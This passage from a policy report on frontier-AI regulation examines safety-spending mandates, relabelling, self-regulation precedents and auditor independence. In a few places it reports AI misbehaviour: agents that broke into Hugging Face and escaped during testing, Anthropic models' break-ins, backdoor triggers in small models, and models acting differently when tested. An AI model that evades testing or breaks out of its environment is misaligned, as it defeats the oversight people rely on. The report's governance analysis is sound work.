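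Staff counts are just as incomplete. Mowshowitz cites a total of about 5,300 employees from Anthropic's filing, but that total doesn't show how many work on safety. The best-known count for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, who told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the long-term dangers of highly capable AI. He did not count security engineers or the people who build content filters.

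Publications show only the research that companies choose to release. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Developers keep much of their capability research secret, so safety's share of their papers probably exceeds its share of their work. Security research is probably underrepresented, because publishing it can help attackers.

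Even if a company keeps perfect records, the share of its research that goes to safety depends on whether it is measured in money, computing power or staff. Suppose Tarn Labs spends $1.4 billion of its $2 billion research budget on computing and $600 million on staff. Safety work receives $80 million of the computing budget and $90 million of the staff budget. That is 5.7 percent of computing, 15 percent of staff and 8.5 percent of the total. A 10 percent floor would require no new spending if it applied to staff, but another $60 million if it applied to computing.

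The gap arises because training a large model takes enormous computing power and relatively few people, while much safety research takes more people and less computing power. Anthropic made this point about its own figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A low share of computing power is therefore weak evidence of neglect, though a very low share can still show that safety staff lack what they need. Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that OpenAI left its safety team with only 1 to 2 percent of computing power after promising 20 percent.

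### What counts as safety work

Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest case to classify as either safety work or product development. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human ratings to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. The researchers set out to align the model with what users wanted, and they reduced some harmful output. They also produced a much better product, which OpenAI would have wanted whether or not the law required safety spending.

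Security spending also serves both the public and the company. Securing model weights keeps them from terrorists, but it also protects a trade secret from competitors, so the company might have done it anyway. If legislators count all security work that reduces a public danger toward a spending minimum, without considering whether companies would have done it anyway, companies will get credit for a great deal of work they already do.

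A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents has an obvious safety purpose, but the developer runs it on every request. If customers send twice as many requests, the cost of running the filter doubles without making the model safer. If that cost counted toward the share of the research budget that a company must spend on safety, a popular company could meet the requirement by selling more.

Interpretability research has the strongest case for counting in full as safety spending, since researchers hope to use it to detect deception that isn't visible in a model's answers. But engineers can use the same tools to find out why a model fails at mathematics and then fix the problem. To decide whether the work counts as safety spending, an inspector would have to know what the team did with its findings.

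Safety test results can't easily settle these arguments, because many of the tests partly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed this by taking dozens of language models and statistically combining each one's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. It then calculated how closely this score correlated with the models' results on each safety test. A correlation near 1 means that companies tend to raise the safety score whenever they build a more capable model.

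Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Tests of social bias and of willingness to behave unethically in text games showed a weak or negative relationship with capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models got worse safety scores. A company couldn't use a rising TruthfulQA score to show that its safety spending had achieved anything, although a more truthful model is still better, however it became truthful.

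Those models are now old, but in April 2026 Arbel still treated the overlap as an obstacle to setting clear standards. Two proposals from November 2026 classify activities instead of test results. Both are by researchers who want to slow AI development by limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability. Such a limit requires the same distinction between capability and safety that a spending floor would.

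Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid it. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they accept that no definition will exactly match the work's real effects.

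A strict rule like this would stop most relabelling of instruction training, but it could also discourage good safety work. Dean and Larsen list data filtering among typical capability activities, so removing dangerous biology from training data, which O'Brien and colleagues found so effective, might need an exemption. Companies would also have a reason to move safety researchers from the teams that train the main models, where their work is mixed with product development, to separate groups whose hours are easier to count.

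### Evidence from other spending rules

The best measurement of relabelling comes from China's tax rule for high-technology companies. From 2008, companies that qualified paid 15 percent tax on profits instead of 25 percent. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 3 percent of its sales on research if it was large, 4 percent if it was medium-sized and 6 percent if it was small. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) examines the tax records.

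Unusually many companies reported research spending just above the minimum. Their other administrative expenses fell at the same point, as would happen if they had relabelled ordinary costs as research. Chen and co-authors estimated that relabelled costs made up 24.2 percent of reported research. Much of the rest was useful, since they estimated that doubling real research raised a company's productivity by 9 percent.

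The estimate could be too low or too high for AI safety. It could be too low because accountants have far more practice at defining research than at defining safety. But tax officials had to watch thousands of Chinese companies, while a regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen, with reporters and former employees watching each one too, so the estimate could also be too high.

India's experience suggests that a required minimum can also lead some companies to spend less. Since 2014, large and profitable Indian companies have had to spend 2 percent of their average profits on social causes such as education and health. At first they could explain a shortfall instead of paying, but the government later added penalties. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) found that companies spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, while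 large companies that had been spending more cut back.

Rajgopal and Tantri later found similar cuts among companies that had volunteered such spending before the law. Those companies also spent more on advertising. One explanation is that the spending no longer set a company apart once the law required it of everyone. Some AI developers use their reputation for safety to attract staff and customers, so they could respond to a mandate in the same way. If lawmakers set a floor of 5 percent, Tarn Labs could cut its safety spending by $70 million and still tell the public that it met the state's standard.

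Lawmakers hoped a spending requirement would lower American health insurance premiums, but insurers responded by spending more on claims. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and quality improvement, or 85 percent for plans sold to large employers, and refund any shortfall to customers. An insurer below the minimum could comply by lowering its premiums or paying more for care. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) found that spending on claims rose by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, while premiums did not change.

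The insurers did spend the money rather than just relabel other costs, but requiring a minimum share removes the reward for doing the same work for less. Suppose Tarn Labs finds a way to run $40 million of safety tests for $10 million. If the minimum is binding, the company must find another $30 million of safety work or break the law, so a lazy manager would keep the expensive tests. Regulators also had to police which costs insurers counted. In 2022 the federal regulator clarified that only costs directly related to quality improvement count, after finding that some insurers had included general overheads.

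China ties its compulsory work-safety funds more closely to danger. Under rules revised in 2022, coal companies must set aside between 5 yuan per ton at open-pit mines and 50 yuan per ton at the underground mines most prone to sudden bursts of gas or rock. Chemical producers set aside a share of revenue, which falls from 4.5 percent of the first 10 million yuan to 0.2 percent of anything above 1 billion. The rules list what companies may buy with the money, such as ventilation and gas monitoring. An AI law could similarly raise the required share when a model crosses a capability threshold.

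Coal-mining deaths in China fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 300 in 2020, according to official figures. Required safety spending may have helped, but the government also closed thousands of small and dangerous mines in those years. The figures also call for caution because Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that provinces' reported accident deaths tended to stop just short of official ceilings. Mine regulators can at least count deaths, but a regulator of frontier AI would have to judge safety spending long before a catastrophe showed whether it had worked.

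### How an auditor could find relabelled work

Quillon AI, another invented developer, spends $10 billion a year on research, of which $400 million, or 4 percent, goes to safety. A new law requires 20 percent. Quillon keeps its total research budget the same and reports a $1.6 billion increase in safety spending. It would report the same increase whether a quarter or three quarters of that money was for existing research relabeled as safety.

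| | A quarter relabelled | Three quarters relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety spending | $2 billion (20 percent) | $2 billion (20 percent) |
| Relabelled spending | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| New safety work | $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| True safety spending | $1.6 billion (16 percent) | $800 million (8 percent) |

Even with three quarters of the increase relabelled, Quillon does twice as much safety work as before. If its reported spending were relabelled to the same extent as Chinese companies' research spending, the true share would be about 15 percent. Supporters can reasonably call either result progress. But a legislature that believed it had secured 20 percent when it had secured 8 might delay other measures.

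An auditor would need Quillon's records from before the law to tell the two cases apart. A relabelled team has the same staff, code and data as last year under a new account name, while a new team has people who recently did other work and whose old computing jobs have stopped or shrunk. The comparison year should come before lawmakers announce the bill, or Quillon could rename its teams early and make the old work look like safety work from the start.

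Dean and Larsen describe a system in which a company would log who ran each research job, when and on which chips, along with its code and data and any further jobs it started. An auditor could follow these links to check whether a supposed safety project had produced training data for the next commercial model. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly selected projects that it classed as outside capability research, with projects that used more computing power more likely to be chosen.

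A sample of 30 projects is large enough to separate Quillon's two cases. Relabelled work makes up 20 percent of its reported safety spending in the better case and 60 percent in the worse one. If the auditor draws projects in proportion to spending and always recognizes relabelled work, the sample should contain about 6 such projects in the better case and about 18 in the worse one. An auditor who took 12 or more as a sign of the worse case would confuse the two only about one time in a hundred. Relabelled work is hard to recognize, however, so the auditor would have to inspect the code and interview staff instead of relying on Quillon's own descriptions.

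Quillon could also leave jobs out of the log. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by using computing power that nobody monitors. He would have third-party auditors verify regular reports on how developers use their computing power. Dean and Larsen also worry about work on computers rented elsewhere, and about executives who never lie outright but tend to choose the convenient classification. They suggest putting the reports in a company's SB 53 framework at first, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement could have worse consequences for it.

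They believe that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If they mean 6 percent of all computing power, audits could detect a large shift away from capability research but would be poor at checking a small required minimum for safety spending. In their invented example of a company's accounts, research outside capabilities takes only 4 percent of computing power, so the whole safety budget would be smaller than the error.

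Limiting capability research also doesn't guarantee more safety research. In an example from Larsen and Dean's summary of the plan, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of computing power. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. A company could meet such a limit by selling more of its existing products.

### Tax credits and government purchasing

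Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes paying companies to do safety research instead of requiring them to do it. The program, called catalytic regulation, includes tax credits for safety research, priority in government purchasing, and tax breaks for customers who buy certified systems. Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies had plenty of money but more profitable uses for it, and Arbel thinks the same is true of AI developers.

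Rewards would be easier to pass than mandates while the federal government opposes most AI regulation. They would also spare Osier AI a new burden. But a company that makes losses can't use an ordinary tax credit until it owes tax, so the government would have to make the credit refundable, which means paying the company in cash.

A credit alone would not solve the competition game, in which each company gained 19 by skipping safety work that cost 10. If the government refunded the entire cost, a company would still gain 9 by skipping the work. Purchasing preferences could remove that incentive if they brought a safe company business worth more than 9, but the government would need a reliable way to certify which companies were safe.

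Arbel concedes that officials would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would make no sense for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. This underestimates how easy relabelling is. With a 20 percent credit, Quillon could describe $1 billion of existing work as safety research and collect $200 million without diverting anything.

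Quillon would also collect $80 million for the $400 million of safety work it already does. The government could pay only for increases, as some research credits do, but that would favor companies that had neglected safety. In simulations based on the Chinese data, Chen and co-authors found that a spending threshold worked better than a tax credit when relabelling was common. This modestly supports a floor, which is also a threshold, though it penalizes companies that fall below it instead of rewarding those that reach it.

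*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes incentives that would begin only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Government would then encourage companies to move resources from the most dangerous research into work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid paying for years of doubtful claims before the danger is clear, but it would work only if officials had agreed on the threshold beforehand and could measure it.

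### A levy for outside researchers

With a levy, the government collects money from developers and gives it to researchers who don't work for them. Britain introduced a similar system for gambling in April 2025, replacing voluntary contributions with a compulsory levy of 0.1 to 1.1 percent of operators' gross takings. A fifth of the proceeds goes to research. Under the voluntary system, gambling companies could choose which organizations to support.

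A levy of 4 percent on Quillon's research budget would raise $400 million. Quillon could not avoid paying by relabeling its own staff, because the money would have to leave the company. It could still try to report a smaller research budget, as it could under a floor. Outside researchers would also be free to study questions that embarrass Quillon and publish what they found.

But the levy gives up the developer's inside knowledge, which is the main reason for doing the work in-house. The grants would also draw on the same small group of specialists, some of whom might leave Quillon's safety team to take them. Quillon might even cut that team to pay the levy. A legislature could reduce this risk by combining a modest levy with duties on the company.

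### A duty to release small models

Outsiders could do more with the levy money if they had a realistic model to study. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any developer that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" of it, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model. Anyone could download the analog within one to three months of the large model's release.

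Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, most of it for 5,700 hours of computing on specialized chips. This is almost certainly too low for a model trained on the same data as its large counterpart. Meta reported using 1.46 million chip hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, a model of that size. At the prices Upadhyay and colleagues used, that much computing would cost about $18 million. This would be a negligible expense for Quillon, but for Osier AI it would be 3 percent of the research budget for each release.

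The proposal's value depends on whether discoveries about small models apply to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever its input contained a secret trigger. They found an adjustment to the model's internal signals that suppressed the behavior. When they transferred the adjustment to somewhat larger models, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 percent to below 5 percent. However, the larger models had only 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In other work that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers transferred adjustments to a model with 8 billion parameters, which is still tiny compared with frontier models.

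Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave in ways that small ones never do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a plausible example, since a small model would probably have lacked the skill. A small model trained on unfiltered data could also contain dangerous biological knowledge, and a developer can't recall a model once the public has downloaded it. Upadhyay and colleagues would allow a delay for security tests, and a regulator might also need the power to refuse a release.

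Relabelling would be difficult, because it's easy to check whether the developer has published the model. An inspector would still have to check that the small model came from the same data as the large one. The idea deserves a trial with one or two models as a cheap supplement to other duties. It can't replace safety work on the large models, because those are the ones the public needs protection from.

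### When a floor would add real work

The Indian experience suggests that companies spending more than a required minimum may cut back to it, so the minimum has to exceed what companies already spend. Lawmakers could forbid any company from reducing its current share, but a company that expected such a rule would hesitate to raise its share in a good year. They could instead set the minimum above every developer's present spending. The 20 percent in Quillon's case would probably be high enough, but such a large increase creates another problem.

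Quillon can't hire $1.6 billion worth of capable safety researchers in a year. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the US government's extra research spending went into higher pay for scientists, because their number grows slowly. A sudden floor would also put much of the money into higher pay, and it would make relabelling more tempting. If the requirement rose by four percentage points a year, Quillon would have to add $400 million of safety work each year for four years, which would give it time to train people and find projects worth doing.

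Separate minimums for staff and computing power would stop companies from meeting the whole requirement with whichever was easier. Computing power is easy to use up now that AI agents can run experiments day and night. Quillon could set thousands of agents to repeat slight variations of a test it had already passed. This work would be new and would fit the legal definition, so an auditor looking only for relabelling would have to accept it.

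Someone outside the company would need the power to reject projects that have no plausible effect on risk. That judgment takes more expertise than checking invoices, and even experts will sometimes be wrong about which research will prove useful. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes the returns on the company's safety investments as unclear. A legislature could sensibly require detailed computing and staff records first, then choose the required percentage after seeing a year of them.

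## Do companies' own safety systems work when no outsider checks them?

SB 53 and the EU Code are too new for anyone to measure whether they prevent accidents. But governments and trade associations have for decades asked factories, banks and aircraft makers to manage their own risks, and researchers have measured some of the results. On the whole, companies dealt well with dangers that cost them money but poorly with those that fell mostly on others, unless an inspector was likely to visit. They did worst when the amount a rule would cost them depended on their own measurements.

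### Factories that had to write plans

The best evidence for management-based regulation comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. Fourteen states required factories to study how they could use or release less of these chemicals and to write a plan, but didn't require them to carry it out. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, just over 31,000 in all. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which factories report their releases each year.

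Bennear found that releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, and that those plants were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Later summaries put the extra reduction at about 30 percent, although it seemed to fade after about six years.

A plan can work without being binding if it uncovers savings. Suppose a paint factory loses $100,000 of solvent a year through leaks that would cost $30,000 to repair. Once the law makes its managers look for the leaks, they have a financial reason to fix them. An AI developer would also gladly fix some problems it found, such as a model's tendency to ignore customers' instructions. But if it found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the safeguards would cost money and bring in no revenue. Bennear's result is therefore weaker evidence about the dangers that frontier AI laws address.

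The main weakness of the study is that factories reported their own releases, usually from estimates. In the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected only about 3 percent of the factories a year. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later working paper on state pollution programs, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A plant that fears a check may correct a number it had understated, which makes its pollution seem to rise.

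Reporting thresholds can also make a decline look larger than it is. A factory that used 10,100 pounds of a chemical one year and 9,900 the next could drop off the register, even though its use had hardly changed. Bennear later estimated that such thresholds might account for as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program asked for similar planning, though no law required it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading American trade association, started the program in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and the public had turned against the whole industry. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the program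 did not require any particular level of performance. Managers had to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the surrounding community about both the risks and the plan.

Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. The code on pollution required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

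King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested the program with the same public register that Bennear used. It followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, and compared plants of similar size that made similar products.

Before the program began, members were dirtier than comparable companies, which should have made improvement easier. But afterward, companies outside the program cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' pace barely changed. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out. Membership may also have hidden careless companies, since outsiders could no longer tell them from careful ones.

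It is less certain that members did worse than that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start.

In 2013, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care did reduce accidents, preventing about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors, so the same self-run program could reduce accidents but neglect pollution.

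Both the state laws and Responsible Care relied on public release data, so the data can't explain why their results differed. The state laws were compulsory, while Responsible Care was a voluntary club that improved its members' reputations. SB 53 is compulsory like the state laws, but the companies it covers also set their own targets, and no agency may inspect their work.

The chemical industry eventually accepted some outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that the industry had replaced its old codes and added a security program with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from government or advocacy groups and judge compliance impartially, often with the help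 of third parties.

### Promises and inspections

Under another EPA policy, companies pay lower penalties if they find, report and fix their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies that commit to doing this follow through, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. The study concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's wish to behave well but can't replace enforcement.

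Companies chose whether to make the promise, and inspectors chose where to look, so the study can't fully separate the effect of inspections from differences between facilities. Inspectors also find more violations where they look harder, which should have made the closely watched facilities look worse, so this probably doesn't explain why they did better. The result is a reason to be cautious about promises an AI developer makes while under investigation, unless someone will check later.

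The American nuclear industry is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But he also described the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

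Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and all of them would suffer if one had a disaster. Nuclear operators competed little with each other, though, because government regulated their markets. An AI developer might worry that helping a rival find its safety problems would give away an advantage.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks are the closest comparison to an AI developer that tests its own model and then applies the safeguards the result requires. A bank must hold capital, money from its shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to its lending. Until 2007, German banks held the same share of capital against almost any company loan. New international rules then let them estimate each borrower's chance of default and hold less capital against safer loans.

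Suppose a bank lent a company €100 million. Under the usual formula in those rules, the bank needed about €7.4 million of capital if it estimated a 1 percent chance of default within a year, and about €9.2 million if it estimated 2 percent. By choosing the lower estimate, the bank could free €1.8 million to lend elsewhere.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically underreported risk, especially where they had the most to gain. The banks had moved their loans to model-based regulation in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. A 2016 working paper by Behn and colleagues estimated that the banks' models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Their 2015 draft reported that loans made under the new rules defaulted more often than the others but required much less capital.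 The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

The study covers one country in a period that included the financial crisis, when even honest forecasts would have been too low. But bad luck wouldn't explain why the errors were larger where banks gained more from them. The banks were also subject to outside checks. German supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, and the results were still biased.

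Behn and colleagues also found that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. A risk model is expensive to build, and banks without one had to keep using the standard formula. Self-assessment can therefore cause entrenchment as well as weak oversight. Tarn Labs could afford a team to find good arguments for placing its model in a lower risk tier, but Osier AI might not.

Under rules that regulators agreed in 2017, a bank can't use its own estimates to reduce its total capital requirement below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. An AI law could similarly require basic safeguards for every model above a certain level of capability, whatever the developer's own tests found.

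### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own engineers certify parts of their designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA had a few dozen staff to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave wrong readings of the plane's angle.

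The final report of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of such employees reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

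The FAA also failed to understand the plane. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not given the agency's certification staff documents about a change that let MCAS move part of the tail about four times as far. Boeing's reviewers were supposed to provide such information, and without it the FAA couldn't ask the right questions.

This is a single case, which investigators studied because it was a disaster. They didn't count the faults that Boeing's reviewers had caught in other designs, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated this work. The findings are strong evidence that delegation can fail when reviewers depend on managers who want the product approved, but they don't show how often this happens.

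### The four conditions, applied to AI

| Case | Could outsiders measure the result? | Was inspection likely? | Were the reviewing staff protected? | How soon did failure show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution plans (worked) | Roughly, from public reports | It varied by state | Not usually | Within a year or two |
| Responsible Care (failed on pollution) | Roughly, from the same reports | No | No | Within a year or two |
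| Nuclear plants (worked) | Partly | Yes | Yes, they came from outside the plant | Quickly, through minor faults |
| German banks (failed) | Only once borrowers defaulted | Yes, but mainly of the models | On paper | After several years |
| Boeing 737 MAX (failed) | Hardly, before the plane flew | Only of some of the work | No | 17 months after it entered service |

No single condition decides whether companies' own safety systems work. The nuclear industry's clearest advantage over Responsible Care was probably inspection, but the German banks show that inspectors must check results as well as methods. The state plans succeeded without much inspection, probably because many of the changes saved factories money.

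Frontier AI safety is hard to measure because there is no equivalent of counting pounds of solvent. Anyone with access to a released model can measure how often its safeguards fail under attack. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and even good tests don't show how likely a catastrophe is. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately programmed millions of diesel cars to clean their exhaust only during official tests, which researchers discovered by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it.

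Inspection offers AI oversight its best chance of improving on the older cases. At the EPA's inspection rate in the 1990s, a factory could expect a visit about once every 33 years. A team of 20 inspectors, each working 220 days a year, could give a dozen frontier developers about 367 inspector-days each. The difficulty is finding inspectors who know enough. If they depended on the developers to explain their own models, they would be in the same position as the FAA.

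Staff who review AI models have some advantages over Boeing's engineers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger, and a good safety researcher can probably find another job more easily than an aircraft engineer. But a reviewer who loses a promotion after giving a model a borderline score would struggle to prove retaliation. Many AI employees also own shares in their employer. If a reviewer at Tarn Labs holds $4 million in shares, an honest report that delays a release and cuts their value by 5 percent costs her $200,000.

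How quickly a failure is discovered depends on the danger. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents within days, while Anthropic took months to discover its own models' break-ins. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a weapon, investigators might never learn which chatbot it was. Developers also replace their models every few months, so evidence about a model may arrive after its successor is in use. The comparison with older industries fails most seriously for catastrophes. Banks can learn from thousands of bad loans, but waiting for several engineered pandemics to learn from would be unacceptable. A regulator would need to study near misses instead, and SB 53 lets companies keep many of those to themselves.

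### Making safety staff harder to remove

A company could give its own reviewers some of the independence that Boeing's lacked. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed protections like those of the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law lets a president dismiss them only for cause. The Fed also pays its costs from interest on government securities instead of asking Congress for money. As a result, a president can't simply order the Fed to stimulate the economy before an election.

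Caputo compared this with OpenAI's arrangements in October 2024. The company's Preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership changed every year, and the company's safety framework did not protect members from removal. The board relied on both groups for information, so it could overrule the chief executive only on the basis of reports from people he controlled.

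Under Caputo's plan, the board would approve appointments to both groups and protect their members from dismissal. The groups would report directly to the board, and a separate fund would pay for them even if the company stopped growing. Suppose the head of testing at Tarn Labs finds that a model can help make biological weapons, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. Today he could replace her with someone more agreeable. Under the plan, she would keep her job and her budget, and the board would hear her findings before the release. These protections might have helped at Boeing, where the reviewers had the crucial information but didn't pass it on.

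A fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth also doesn't grow with it, so in five years Tarn Labs' testers could have ten times as many experiments to run on the same budget. Their pay should also not depend on the share price. Otherwise, even if they were protected from dismissal, they would have a large financial reason to approve a release.

Some pressure on safety staff would remain even with good rules. After the crashes, Congress barred aircraft makers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The banks' experience is more discouraging, because international rules had required them to separate the staff responsible for risk models from the staff who made loans. This protected risk staff from individual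 loan officers, but the whole bank profited from a low estimate of risk.

A protected safety team also needs a board that will support it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days and most of the board left. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though its members may have agreed with the decision.

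Outside enforcement can make such arrangements harder to undo. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved a safety committee with the power to halt releases. That power is useful, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any release. Legal protection can also fail. In 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, another of Caputo's models, without claiming the kind of cause the statute required.

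Caputo accepts that companies would still need external regulation. A protected team could not report incidents the company had missed, and it would apply whatever thresholds the company had chosen, however weak. It could also hold back only its own company's model, so if rivals kept releasing theirs, investors would soon ask why they were paying for a team they could not overrule.

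## Who should check the developers, and who should pay the checkers?

An outside auditor can have the same conflict of interest as the developer if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Most American plans for checking frontier developers have this weakness. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

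The small number of developers adds to the pressure on auditors. Suppose an auditor has six clients that each pay $5 million a year. If it fails one client's model and that client leaves, the auditor loses a sixth of its income. An accounting firm with 600 such clients would lose less than 0.2%. External oversight is still likely to improve on self-assessment, but the best evidence for it comes from a system in which someone other than the audited company assigned the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

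### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

After a court order in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat made the plants with the greatest potential to pollute hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution board, which could order the plant to close. The plant picked the auditor and paid the fee.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new two-year arrangement. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

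Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Separate technical teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors whose figures agreed with the repeat measurements earned more.

The old system was close to useless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that exceeded the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements in the same period reported more honestly at the plants they had been assigned, so better incentives, and not just better auditors, explain much of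 the change.

Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board, made most of the cuts.

Because Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, they couldn't say which mattered most. The package also relied on pollution having a correct measurement, which a second team could check by putting its own probe into the same chimney. AI evaluators seldom have such a clear standard to check against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessors want to know. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if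 an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

Repeating an AI test could catch an auditor who had softened a score. It couldn't reveal that both teams had used a bad test.

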